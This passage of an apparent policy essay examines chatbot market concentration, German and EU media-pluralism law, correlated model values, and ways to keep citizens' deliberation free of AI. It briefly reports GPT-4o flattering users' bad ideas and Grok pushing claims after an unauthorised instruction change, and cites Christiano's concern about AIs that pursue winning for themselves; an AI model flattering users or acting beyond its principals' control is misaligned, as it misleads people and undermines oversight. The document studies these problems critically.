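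The first two rows come from 林's *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (2026), and the third from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that the May figure was ChatGPT's first below 50%. On the October figures, the market is about as concentrated as one split equally between two or three companies.

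Similarweb doesn't count phone apps, so it misses much of Gemini's use on Android. Google announced in August that the Gemini app had a billion monthly users, but that total excludes the Gemini features in Gmail and Docs, as well as AI Mode in Google Search, which has itself passed a billion. A monthly user may have opened the app only once, so time spent is a better guide to influence.

The result also depends on which services count as competitors. *KI im Mediensektor* (2026), a German discussion of AI and media law, describes chatbots and search engines as converging. ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google does, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview with an OpenAI manager. If these two services made up the whole market for looking things up, Google would have five-sixths of it.

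A provider's share of total use can also differ from its share of moral advice. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, but at 18 billion messages a week, that was about 340 million. Suppose a general assistant has 60% of all conversations, a companion app has 10% and a third service has 30%. If moral questions make up 30% of conversations on the companion app but 2% on the other two, the companion app handles about 62% of moral questions.

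Someone has to classify private conversations to produce such figures, and it shouldn't be the government. Television researchers use a panel of households that agree to have their viewing recorded. A similar panel of volunteers could let software on their own devices count the topics of their conversations and report only the totals.

Models inside other companies' products are harder to count. Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini, so a person asking Siri for advice may be using Google's model without knowing it. German broadcasting law can attribute a channel to a company that regularly supplies a substantial part of its airtime. AI providers could report to a regulator how many answers their models supply through each product, so that those answers could similarly be attributed to them.

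### The German presumption at 30%

Germany has directly limited power over public opinion since the 1990s. Media Ownership Monitor's *Rechtliche Bestandsaufnahme* explains that the Federal Constitutional Court requires legislators to act before anyone dominates public opinion, because damage to a media system is hard to undo. Competition law isn't enough to prevent this, since a company can follow every rule about prices and rivals and still have too much influence over what people think.

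Section 60 of the Medienstaatsvertrag, the media treaty between the sixteen German states, presumes that a company has dominant opinion power if its television channels reach an average audience share of 30% over a year (reprinted in Media Perspektiven, *Medienrechtliche Staatsverträge in der Fassung des Siebten Medienänderungsstaatsvertrages*, 2025). At 25% the same presumption applies if the company also dominates a related market, such as newspapers. A company with dominant opinion power may not get further channels, and it must sell holdings, reduce its position in related markets or accept measures that protect variety. One such measure gives an independent producer at least 260 minutes of airtime a week, over which the channel has no editorial control.

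The presumption has features that would suit chatbots. It covers growth as well as mergers, it doesn't require officials to judge anybody's opinions, and it offers remedies short of a break-up. A regulator could stop a dominant provider from buying rivals or paying to be the default assistant on new phones, though it couldn't sensibly order a chatbot to turn away users. It could also adapt the rule about airtime by requiring answers to moral questions to come with a button that shows the reply of an unrelated company's model.

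An AI provider's market share is hard to calculate because it is unclear which services to count. Television, by contrast, has a settled list of channels and an agreed way to measure viewing. Every estimate in the table puts ChatGPT above 30% among chatbots, but its share could fall below 30% if the market included Google Search.

Germany has had trouble adding up influence across different media. In 2005 the publisher Axel Springer tried to buy the television group ProSiebenSat.1, which had about 22% of viewers. The media concentration commission (KEK) converted the influence of Springer's newspapers and magazines into an equivalent television share, calculated a combined share of more than 40%, and refused to approve the purchase. The Federal Administrative Court held in 2014 that the refusal had been unlawful, long after the deal had collapsed. Any conversion between chatbots, search and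 newspapers would be open to the same challenge.

The 30% rule does not apply to chatbots today. According to IRIS, a European legal newsletter, the KEK itself concluded that a law about conventional television is no longer adequate because people are moving to platforms that use algorithms and AI. The largest private group, RTL, had only 21.5% of viewers in 2024.

### A limit based on revenue

Deutschlandfunk's *Einigung auf neuen Staatsvertrag für die digitale Medienwelt* (2026) reports that the German states' Broadcasting Commission adopted a draft replacement on 17 September 2026. According to Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026), an article in a media union's magazine, the new rules would cover the whole "opinion market", including platforms and AI providers. A company with more than €4 billion of advertising and distribution revenue in Germany would be presumed dominant,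 though it could rebut this. The states haven't agreed on the €4 billion figure.

Revenue is easier to audit than influence, but it is a poor measure of a chatbot's influence because most users pay nothing. If 30 million Germans used a chatbot and one in twelve paid €240 a year for a subscription, the provider would earn €600 million. That is less than a sixth of the €4 billion threshold, even though the chatbot would be advising more than a third of the country. Google would probably exceed the threshold through search advertising, regardless of how many people used Gemini. The draft also refers to revenue from journalistic content, which a chatbot may not have.

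Georgios Gounalakis, who chairs the KEK, objects that revenue alone cannot establish opinion power, and that variety can be in danger before any company becomes dominant. The draft would end his commission's power to decide cases, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the arithmetic supports his objection. A better test would presume dominance if a provider passed a threshold for either revenue or share of use in a panel.

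Remedies under the draft could go as far as splitting up a company's businesses or opening its advertising sales or distribution to others, according to Menschen Machen Medien's *Marktmacht von Big Tech begrenzen* (2026). Ballweber's *Warten auf den Staatsvertrag* (2026) calls the hope that the treaty will curb the large platforms wishful thinking for now.

### European law on markets and mergers

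The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. A company normally qualifies if it is worth at least €75 billion or has €7.5 billion of yearly turnover in the EU, and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users there. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, above the monthly user threshold. But chatbots aren't among the ten kinds of service the Act covers, so the Commission would have to treat ChatGPT as a search engine or a "virtual assistant" to apply the Act to it.

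The EU's Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to let users move their data and to open certain features to rivals. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and whether chatbot companies qualify for Google's search data. This could help people find an alternative to Gemini. But the Act protects competition and doesn't limit how large a gatekeeper may become.

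The European Media Freedom Act addresses variety of opinion more directly. Article 22 requires member states to assess how media mergers affect pluralism, including mergers involving online platforms that give access to media content. But it would not apply to an AI provider whose chatbot gained a billion users without the provider buying another company. Germany also left its concentration law out of the first round of changes it made in response to the Act (Rundfunkkommission der Länder, *Diskussionsentwurf*, 2025).

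The EU's data protection law already gives people a right to portability, which lets them take the personal data they have given one provider to another. This should include what they type into a chatbot. The law does not clearly cover the profile an assistant has inferred about them, which is what makes it inconvenient to leave.

A person who moves their profile to a new provider after a change of heart could carry over an outdated picture of themselves. In the DeepMind model described earlier, an assistant holds people back because its picture of them is out of date. Users should therefore be able to read the profile, correct it or leave it behind.

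Governments can also fund alternatives. Switzerland's Apertus is one, and the EU has put about €20 million into OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for European languages. A public model gives a regulator something to compare commercial answers with, even if few people use it. But it needs protection from whoever is in government. Germany funds its public broadcasters through a household charge calculated by an independent commission, yet the states failed to adopt the increase the commission recommended for 2025.

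| Instrument | What it can do about a dominant chatbot | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German 30% presumption | Nothing, because it covers national private television | In force |
| Draft German media treaty | Presume dominance above a revenue threshold | Draft, which needs agreement and ratification by all sixteen states |
| Digital Markets Act | Require portability and access for rivals | In force, with no category for chatbots |
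| Media Freedom Act, Article 22 | Review mergers for their effect on pluralism | In force, but Germany hasn't yet adapted its concentration law |
| EU data protection law | Let users take the data they provided | In force |
| Publicly funded models | Offer an alternative | Some governments fund them, and no EU law requires it |

### Would three providers be better than one?

The lock-in threshold of 1 in Qiu and colleagues' model is one way to compare the two. They did not study competing providers, so the calculation here is this reference's own and uses made-up trust levels.

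With 100 users and trust of 0.15 each way, a single provider has a product of 100 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25, which is above the threshold. If the users are divided equally among three providers that each learn only from their own customers, each loop has about 33 users and a product of 0.75, so the echo fades and all three groups eventually find the right answer.

| Arrangement | Product |
|---|---|
| One provider | 2.25 |
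| Three equal providers, separate users and separate training data | 0.75 each |
| The same, but each gives its rivals' users one-sixth of the weight it gives its own | 1.00 |
| Three providers that all learn from the whole population | 2.25 |
| Separate training data, with users divided as in October's web traffic | 1.25, 0.54 and 0.26 |
| Everybody consults all three and trusts each of them at 0.15 | 6.75 |

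When all three providers learn from everyone, each user's views influence all three models. The three companies then form a single feedback loop, and competition between them no longer helps. This happens once each provider gives its rivals' users as little as a sixth of the weight it gives its own. Providers could easily learn from each other's users, because people post text online that they wrote with one chatbot, and other companies train on it.

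The last row shows a risk for people who check one chatbot against another. If all three models have learned from the same people, their agreement is not independent confirmation, and a careful user who treats it as such strengthens the loop.

Dividing the market may also do less than these figures suggest. Splitting users among providers doesn't lower the product if each provider treats all its users as one source. Three groups could then still go wrong, but probably in different directions, and a disagreement between them would at least show that some group was mistaken.

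### How alike the models are

Tests of different companies' models suggest that their training is far from independent. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so models' errors may become more alike as the models improve.

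The closest evidence on values, as opposed to metaphors or exam questions, is the political lean that IssueBench found models share on some issues. But *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl et al., 2024) found that models from different parts of the world judged political figures differently. Adding one foreign model might therefore make a country more independent than adding three more American ones, although it may also bring a foreign government's censorship.

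Models can also become alike by learning from each other's output. In an extension of the DeepMind model, assistants move towards one another as well as towards their users. With the model's default settings, two people who never meet, and whose circumstances suit values of +1 and −1, end up at about +0.43 and −0.43 if each assistant learns from the other as fast as it learns from its own user. To monitor this, a regulator could run the test of moral questions described earlier on every large model each year and publish how often the answers agree.

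### A company's principles as a central pull

Providers also shape their models on purpose, and many now train them on a written set of principles, sometimes called a constitution. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* represents these principles as a fixed point towards which the company pulls every assistant, whatever its user believes.

Suppose the company's principles are at 0, midway between two groups at +1 and −1, and influence the assistant as strongly as its user does. The assistant settles halfway between the principles and its user, and the user drifts towards it. With the default settings, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 without any contact between them. If the company's principles completely outweigh the user, the groups end up at +0.33 and −0.33. They don't reach 0, because people's own experience keeps pulling them back.

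But few companies have neutral principles. If a company's principles are at +1, the first group doesn't move, while the second moves from −1 to 0. The company and its closest admirers would notice no change, and the community that disagrees with them most would bear all of the harm. With one dominant provider, every such community is pulled toward the same principles.

Some of this pull is welcome, and hardly anybody objects if a model discourages all its users from poisoning people. The DeepMind researchers suggest that a constitution could set outer limits instead of a single point. Groups within those limits would then feel no pull. Alternatively, the researchers suggest, a constitution could contain different principles for different contexts.

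*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a way to choose an AI's answers without relying on one company's list of values. Software learns many people's preferences, with a compact model for each person. The AI writes several possible answers, a "jury" of these models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When values change, the provider adds new jurors, who answer only a small set of questions, instead of retraining the whole system. In tests with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could change the result substantially. Whoever picks the jury therefore has a good deal of power, but outsiders can see who is on it, whereas ordinary training makes it difficult to see whose preferences count.

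### Published principles and self-restraint

Disclosure is a lighter requirement than a cap, but no EU law makes a provider publish the principles it trains its models on. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and keep technical documentation that includes what they designed the model to optimise for. They must give the authorities this documentation on request, but the public doesn't see it.

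Some companies publish their principles anyway. The constitution that Anthropic released in January 2026 for its general-access Claude models notes that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Claude is supposed to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and by default keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself, as many professionals do with the public. The document also favours "independent thinking over reliance on Claude". These are good aims, and publishing them lets outsiders check the model's behaviour against them.

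There are strong reasons not to rely on AI companies to restrain themselves. A company can rewrite its principles whenever it likes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that written principles represent values poorly, because vague phrases fail in new situations, companies then have to patch them, and political slogans can capture them. Companies also face commercial pressure to let users hand over their moral judgement, since users tend to prefer the conversations in which they do.

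In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' bad ideas, although its published guidelines prohibited its models from flattering people. It had to withdraw the update within days, and later explained that it had relied too much on users' immediate feedback and that some of its testers had felt something was off. A few weeks later Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing those instructions. The Grok case shows how easily a chatbot can be steered, since one edit changed the answers that everybody received.

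A regulator could reasonably require providers to publish their principles and standing instructions, with a dated record of every change. The annual survey described earlier could then look for shifts in opinion after each change. Disclosure would make it easier for outsiders to tell a deliberate change from an accidental one, though it wouldn't reduce any provider's influence.

### When a government controls the cap

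Any authority that can punish a provider for its size can also threaten it over its opinions. In July 2025 the American broadcasting regulator approved the sale of CBS's owner after obtaining the buyer's promise to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of news bias. Governments can also exempt friendly companies from review, as Hungary's did in 2018 when it declared a merger of more than 400 pro-government media outlets to be of national strategic importance.

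Some governments already try to influence what AI models say, even without a cap on any one provider's influence. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". An American executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only models that are "ideologically neutral", and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. The power to break up AI companies would give such governments a strong means of enforcing their demands.

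German law tries to keep media regulators independent of the state. In its comments on the AI Act, Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz (2025) opposes giving media oversight to a federal agency that takes instructions from ministers. But the new draft would weaken this independence by letting companies reduce the revenue that counts towards the threshold if they make approved "public value" content easy to find. A related proposal, described in Menschen Machen Medien's *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* (2026), would regularly put such journalism into people's personal feeds. Even if the journalism is excellent, a provider near the threshold would have a financial reason to please whoever decides what counts as public value.

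Without a cap, however, providers would still be exposed to government influence. One dominant provider is the easiest target, because officials need to pressure only one company to reach most of the population. Ballweber reports a related worry, raised at a media conference in Munich in October 2026, that American technology companies have been moving away from the democratic centre under the influence of the Trump administration. With five or six providers in several countries, a government would have to win over or frighten each of them.

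A cap seems worth having if the law leaves officials little discretion. The statute should set the threshold as a number, and a body that ministers can't instruct should measure whether a company exceeds it. The law should forbid any remedy that depends on what a model says, and any discount for carrying favoured content. The company should choose among the permitted remedies and have a right to go to court. The cap should also apply to publicly funded models, since otherwise a government could limit private rivals while promoting its own chatbot.

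## Setting up deliberation without AI

Even if several AI providers shared the market, people could do most of their moral arguing while consulting a chatbot. A society can set aside some occasions for deliberation without AI.

Deliberating without AI protects independent judgement and gives people practice in arguing. It also helps listeners trust that speakers mean what they say. If a chatbot wrote a woman's speech about why she never forgave her father, her listeners can't tell whether it describes her life or was just written to sound moving.

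A total ban on AI would shut out some people who need its help to take part, and recent evidence suggests it would also make some discussions worse. So a designer has to decide which kinds of AI help to allow, and when.

### Which kinds of help to allow

Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lot to study a public question and make recommendations. Organisers have run more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide, according to *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext. The paper compares skills such as reasoning, listening and tolerating conflict to muscles that weaken without use, and sorts AI tools by whether they exercise a skill or replace it. The table applies that distinction to six kinds of AI help.

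| Help | While people prepare | While they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | Allow | Staff collect questions and answer them for everybody |
| Translation | Allow | Allow, with a human interpreter where possible |
| Drafting what a member will say | Bar | Bar |
| Generating arguments | Only in a briefing that everyone receives | Bar |
| Moderating | AI may help to train human facilitators | Bar AI from deciding who speaks |
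| Summarising | Allow, with the originals attached | Only as a rough draft that members correct |

It is hardest to decide whether to exclude AI from summarising. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that AI summaries let consultations include tens of thousands of people while preserving minority views that would otherwise disappear. Its example is Engaged California, a state programme whose first consultation asked residents how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. No team of officials could read that many responses quickly. But Chwalisz and colleagues report that practitioners feel a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions when a model summarises the transcript for the group. In an assembly of a hundred people, members can write the summary themselves, and arguing over the wording is a large part of the exercise.

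### Juries and chatbots

Courts have the longest experience of keeping outside help away from ordinary people making a decision. Trials work by letting each side challenge the other's evidence. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 101. Cautionary Admonitions* (2025) bans jurors from doing their own research because the parties cannot examine or respond to what a juror finds at home. This reason applies to chatbots whether or not they are accurate, and to moral questions as well. If a chatbot privately changes one town councillor's mind, the other councillors never get a chance to answer its argument.

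Courts differ on whether jury instructions should name AI. The Ninth Circuit's *Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction for federal judges in the western United States, forbids any research, including dictionaries and internet searches, but does not mention AI. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Conduct of jurors* (2025), in force since the end of that year, bars "artificial intelligence (AI), such as ChatGPT". Naming AI makes sense because some jurors may not think of asking a chatbot as research. But lists of products go out of date and can contain errors. New Mexico's list of search engines, for example, includes Safari, which is a browser. For California's civil juries, the California Lawyers Association (2026) suggested a sensible compromise in which a general instruction bans online tools and "applications", including those that work offline, and judges add examples where a case needs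 them.

Jurors break these rules anyway. In June 2026 a prospective juror in Georgia asked ChatGPT about a murder case and shared its answer with others waiting for jury selection. The judge held the juror in contempt, released the whole group and postponed the trial to November (Court TV, *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case*, 2026). In the same week a judge in Los Angeles ended a civil trial because a juror had researched it online and shared the results (Curcio, *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct*, 2026). Repeating the rule does not always prevent this. In 2022 an Australian judge had to abort a trial because a juror had done their own research, even though the judge had told the jury at least 17 times not to (The Conversation, *Lehrmann trial aborted after juror accessed own information*).

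In 2015, England and Wales made it a crime for jurors to research their case. In *Contempt of Court*, the Crown Prosecution Service lists researching a case and sharing the results as separate offences, and notes that a conviction bars a person from jury service for ten years.

All three breaches came to light through luck or carelessness. The Georgia and Los Angeles jurors talked to other people, and somebody found the Australian juror's material during routine tidying. A juror who asks a chatbot a question on a phone at home, and tells no one, leaves no such material behind. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) says that no one has yet reported a civil verdict overturned because a juror used AI, but that such use has probably gone undetected. Even when a court suspects AI use, someone has to establish which chatbot the juror used, what it answered, and whether the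 answer affected the verdict.

### The conclave of 2025

The Catholic Church relies much less on trust. On 7 May 2025, 133 cardinals entered the Sistine Chapel to elect a pope. They had given up their phones, the Vatican had switched off its mobile signal, and technicians had installed jamming equipment. Cooks, drivers and other staff swore an oath of secrecy under threat of excommunication. The cardinals elected Leo XIV the next day on the fourth ballot, by a majority of at least two-thirds.

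The Catholic Church began locking up papal electors in the thirteenth century, largely to end long deadlocks and keep kings from interfering. The same measures also prevent the electors from consulting chatbots. They are practical because the electors are few, stay in one place and usually finish within days. Nobody could isolate a whole electorate like this, or even a citizens' assembly that meets on weekends for six months.

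The conclave's isolation also covers only the last stage, when the cardinals talk and vote without outside help. For about two weeks beforehand, they met daily, with interpreters, to discuss the state of the Church, and went home in the evenings to their phones and newspapers. A cardinal could have asked an AI about every candidate during that time.

### From AI mediators to AI preparation

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It was named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose a winner with a voting rule. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system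 revised it. People preferred the AI's statement to one written by a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

The AI outperformed human mediators who were other participants, not professionals, so the comparison was not especially demanding. The more serious criticism is that members never talked to each other and only exchanged text with the AI. Chwalisz and colleagues class such consensus generators among the tools that replace a skill, because members avoid the discomfort of facing someone who disagrees. The system also did nothing to correct factual errors. Its supporters can reply that polls, the usual alternative, are worse. *AI Mediation for Deliberation*, a later paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that polls cover only a few judgements, leave no room for discussion and depend on how the questions are worded.

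Later work moved the AI out of the discussion and into the preparation for it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this on 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. One of the team, Michiel Bakker, had also worked on the Habermas Machine. Participants read a short neutral briefing on one of three policies, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. Then, for seven minutes, they did one of three things:

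- talked to a chatbot that asked them questions and had instructions not to push them towards a view
- answered similar questions alone in writing
- watched an unrelated video

After that, each group discussed the policy by text message, with no chatbot taking part.

The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists first developed for parliamentary debates. The index rates each relevant message on whether it takes part in the conversation, how fully it justifies its position, whether it appeals to the common good, how much respect it shows for the people affected, others' demands and counterarguments, and whether it tries to find agreement. A group's score is the average of its messages' scores. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and those that had reflected alone (d = 0.27). About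 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect.

The gain came from groups whose members disagreed. In the 88 groups where everyone started on the same side, the chatbot made no clear difference, and the discussions were worse overall. A like-minded community therefore can't expect the chatbot to make up for a lack of disagreement.

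This is good evidence against a blanket ban, but the index doesn't measure whether a group reached a wise decision, or whether anyone could argue better a month later. It favours formal reasoning, so a man who says only that police have stopped him four times this year may score poorly even if he changes everybody's mind. It also doesn't compare groups with each other, so it wouldn't show whether a single chatbot had led 128 groups to the same respectable arguments. The same Google model coached the participants and marked their messages, so it may have rewarded the style of argument it encourages. Li and colleagues checked its marks against a second Google model and against human judgement on 108 messages, and found them reliable.

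The chatbot does not seem to have steered people's opinions. Those who used it changed their minds sooner, with 30% moving on a seven-point scale before the discussion, against 17% of those who watched the video. By the end, though, the average change was about the same in every condition, and no condition pushed opinion in a different direction from the others. Differences of opinion within groups shrank most after the chatbot, by 0.56 points against 0.37 after the video. The researchers suggest that preparation helps people build agreement. But groups could also agree more because one chatbot had prepared all their members, so the result is ambiguous for a designer who worries about narrowing the range of opinion.

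Li and colleagues built their chatbot to ask questions, and they stress that commercial chatbots, which people use to get answers, might not have the same effect.

### What people lose by leaning on AI

Whether an AI asks or answers also matters for skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 as an aid for mathematics practice with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in the exam, which they all took without AI. A second version, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers, improved practice even more and did almost no harm to exam results.

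Adults with established skills may lose them too. Doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before the clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop. In experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, people who learned about a topic from AI summaries wrote shorter and less original advice about it than people who had followed web links. Their advice was also more alike, a small example of narrowing.

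None of these studies concerns moral argument, and Li and colleagues conclude in their review of research that the effect seems to depend on how people use the tool. But arguing is a skill too, and citizens' assemblies can't maintain it on their own. A thousand assemblies of a hundred people each would give practice to 100,000 people, a tiny part of any large country's population. Most people would need to practise in schools, union branches, congregations and clubs.

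### Four steps

Taken together, the evidence favours letting AI help people prepare and keeping it out of the discussion and the decision. Suppose a county assembly of a hundred people has to decide whether care homes may give residents with dementia an AI companion that imitates a dead husband or wife. It could work in this order:

1. Each member privately writes down a view, without AI.
2. Members prepare, with AI if they like.
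3. They discuss the question in person, without AI.
4. They vote by secret ballot.

Nobody has tested the whole sequence. The October experiment tested something close to the second and third steps, and the other steps have less direct support.

The private statement records what members thought before they all consulted similar sources. Lawyers keep first drafts for a similar reason. *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), in the Queensland Law Society's magazine *Proctor*, warns that a chatbot asked to tidy a witness's statement may produce a document that is no longer the witness's account. It advises solicitors to keep the original in case they need to prove that nothing was invented. An assembly member could use a first draft to see how far their view had moved, and why.

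In the October experiment, however, writing alone did not improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did (d = 0.14). People who write out a position tend to collect reasons for it. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in 2013 that people became more moderate when they had to explain step by step how a policy would work, but not when they had to give reasons for supporting it. So members should first describe what would happen in the care home on an ordinary Tuesday before saying what they think. They should also keep the page private, so that nobody feels obliged to defend it. Even then, organisers should expect this step to produce a useful record but not to improve the discussion.

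Assisted preparation has the best evidence, and it also helps people who find official documents hard to read. The objection is that a hundred people may consult the same model, and its questions will determine what they think about. A chatbot that always asks about the resident's consent, and never about the grandchildren who visit, can shape the debate without arguing for anything. Organisers should therefore publish the chatbot's instructions, and they could offer two chatbots built on unrelated models and assign members to them at random. If the two groups ended up with different views, at least one of the models would be steering its users. Detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size that biased writing assistants produced, would take nearly 400 people per model. One assembly is too small, but eight could pool their results.

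Unassisted discussion gives members practice in deliberating and lets them judge whether a speaker is sincere. Much of the benefit also comes from the discussion itself. In the October experiment, most of the differences in what participants reported about themselves disappeared after the groups talked, however they had prepared. But confident members can spread errors, and nobody can check a figure on the spot. Members can write factual questions on a board for staff to look up during a break and answer for everyone. Splitting the assembly into tables that compare notes only occasionally would also keep one early speaker from setting the direction for the whole room.

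A secret vote protects members from pressure by their friends if they have changed their minds, and by the rest of the assembly if they haven't. It also makes votes harder to buy. Cardinals electing a pope disguise their handwriting on the ballot. The argument against secrecy is that nobody has to answer for their vote. American judges can ask each juror in open court whether the verdict is really theirs, and a juror who had only followed a chatbot might find that question uncomfortable. The assembly can partly make up for this by publishing the reasons of both the majority and the minority, written by its members. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3550. Pre-Deliberation Instructions* (2025) has a good rule for voting, which is that each juror must decide for themselves, but only after discussing the evidence with the others.

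### How the arrangement can fail

Members may spend three weekends deliberating without AI on options that an AI chose. Officials increasingly use chatbots to draft agendas and briefing papers, and a model that lists four options for the care homes may leave out the one a local nurse would have suggested. Organisers can check for this by asking members to list the issues that matter to them before they open the briefing pack. If the pack omits many of those issues, the preparation was too narrow. Every document should come with a note on how its writers used AI, and members should be able to add options and call their own witnesses.

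Secret use of AI is harder to detect. Software for detecting AI writing makes too many mistakes to justify an accusation. Organisers can look for the same unusual phrase at tables that haven't met, or for members who can't explain a point they have just made. They can also estimate how common cheating is without exposing anyone. Each member tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether they used AI during the discussion. If 60 of 100 people answer "yes", about 50 did so because of the coin. The other ten are among the 50 or so who answered truthfully, which suggests that around 20% cheated. With a hundred members, that estimate could easily be ten points out. An assembly with real power, such as the one Landemore and Tang would put in charge of ending an AI slowdown, would tempt far more people to cheat than a county's debate about care homes.

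A strict ban can also exclude people. Deaf members may rely on live captions, and a member who can't speak may use a device that predicts the next word. Organisers should compare who accepted the invitation, who dropped out and who spoke, by language, disability and schooling. If people with little schooling stop coming after the second meeting, the rules may be the reason. Courts show that jurors can get help and still decide independently. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13-110A NMRA* (2025) requires a special instruction whenever a juror doesn't speak English or has a hearing impairment, and an interpreter may go into the jury room to translate but not to take part. The conclave lets a cardinal who is too ill to write choose another elector, under oath, to fill in his ballot. AI tools could likewise carry a member's words to the others without supplying the content. Word prediction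 is a borderline case, since suggestions can shift the views of the person typing. The member should decide whether to use it, but organisers can at least turn off whole-sentence suggestions.

The last danger is that people follow the steps without deliberating. They could hand in their phones, read aloud what a chatbot helped them write the night before, and vote, and the records would look perfect. To detect this, an observer could count how often speakers respond to the previous speaker, and organisers could hold an anonymous vote before the discussion as well as after it. In the October experiment, people who hadn't prepared moved by an average of 0.70 points on the seven-point scale during a single short discussion, and those who had prepared with the chatbot moved by 0.55. Some members will have good reasons not to move, but if hardly anyone in a hundred does over three weekends, they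 are probably reciting what they prepared.

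## Making safeguards survive competition

Safeguards take time and money, so a company, town or country that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't. A county can spend three weekends discussing care homes without using AI and not fall behind the county next door. But a company that delays its next model by a year may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a country that orders such a delay may lose income or military strength.

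Defenders of the slave trade in Britain argued that if British merchants stopped, the French and the Dutch would carry the same people across the Atlantic and keep the profit. They were partly right, since ships from other countries continued the trade into the 1860s. Britain responded by sending warships to the West African coast and pressing other governments to sign treaties. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. Britain could do this because it was very rich and had the strongest navy in the world, but most actors who adopt a safeguard are in a weaker position.

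### Separating deliberation from competition

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a way for people to keep deliberating while they compete. He uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking to each other and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars.

Christiano argues that competition pushes people to become the kind of people who can win a fight, to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt whichever ideologies spread best. He thinks that if they could deliberate freely, they would rely on an AI only when they trusted its judgement more than their own, and would hold views they believed. He expects competition to speed up as AI systems do more of it, and fears that this will lead to a future humanity doesn't want.

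One remedy is to pause the competition. In Christiano's example, two rivals could stop fighting until they had worked out what they wanted, but they would also have to stop any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano considers the idea too uncertain and distant to rely on, though he doesn't dismiss it. Hanson's objection to the long reflection, that it would require a very intrusive government, applies here too.

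Christiano therefore proposes decoupling deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob keep competing, but arrange things so that the outcome of their deliberation doesn't depend on who wins. Some institutions already do this on a small scale. The secret ballot, for example, makes votes harder to buy. People can also compete first and deliberate afterwards, but by then years of fighting will have changed them.

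AI could make decoupling much easier:

1. Alice and Bob each get an AI that does what its owner intends, a property called intent alignment.
2. The AI systems make money, protect their owners and fight if necessary.
3. Alice and Bob could add so little to these efforts that they are free to spend their time deliberating.
4. Once Alice knows what she wants, she tells her AI how to use the influence it has gathered.

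The plan works only if Alice's obedient AI can compete as well as an AI that answers to nobody. If it can't, her best strategy is to build an AI that pursues winning for its own sake, and she may end up competing against it. Society would then pursue whatever goals the most capable AI systems happened to have. Christiano thinks how people resolve moral disagreements shouldn't depend on which AI design makes the most money.

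### Christiano's doubts

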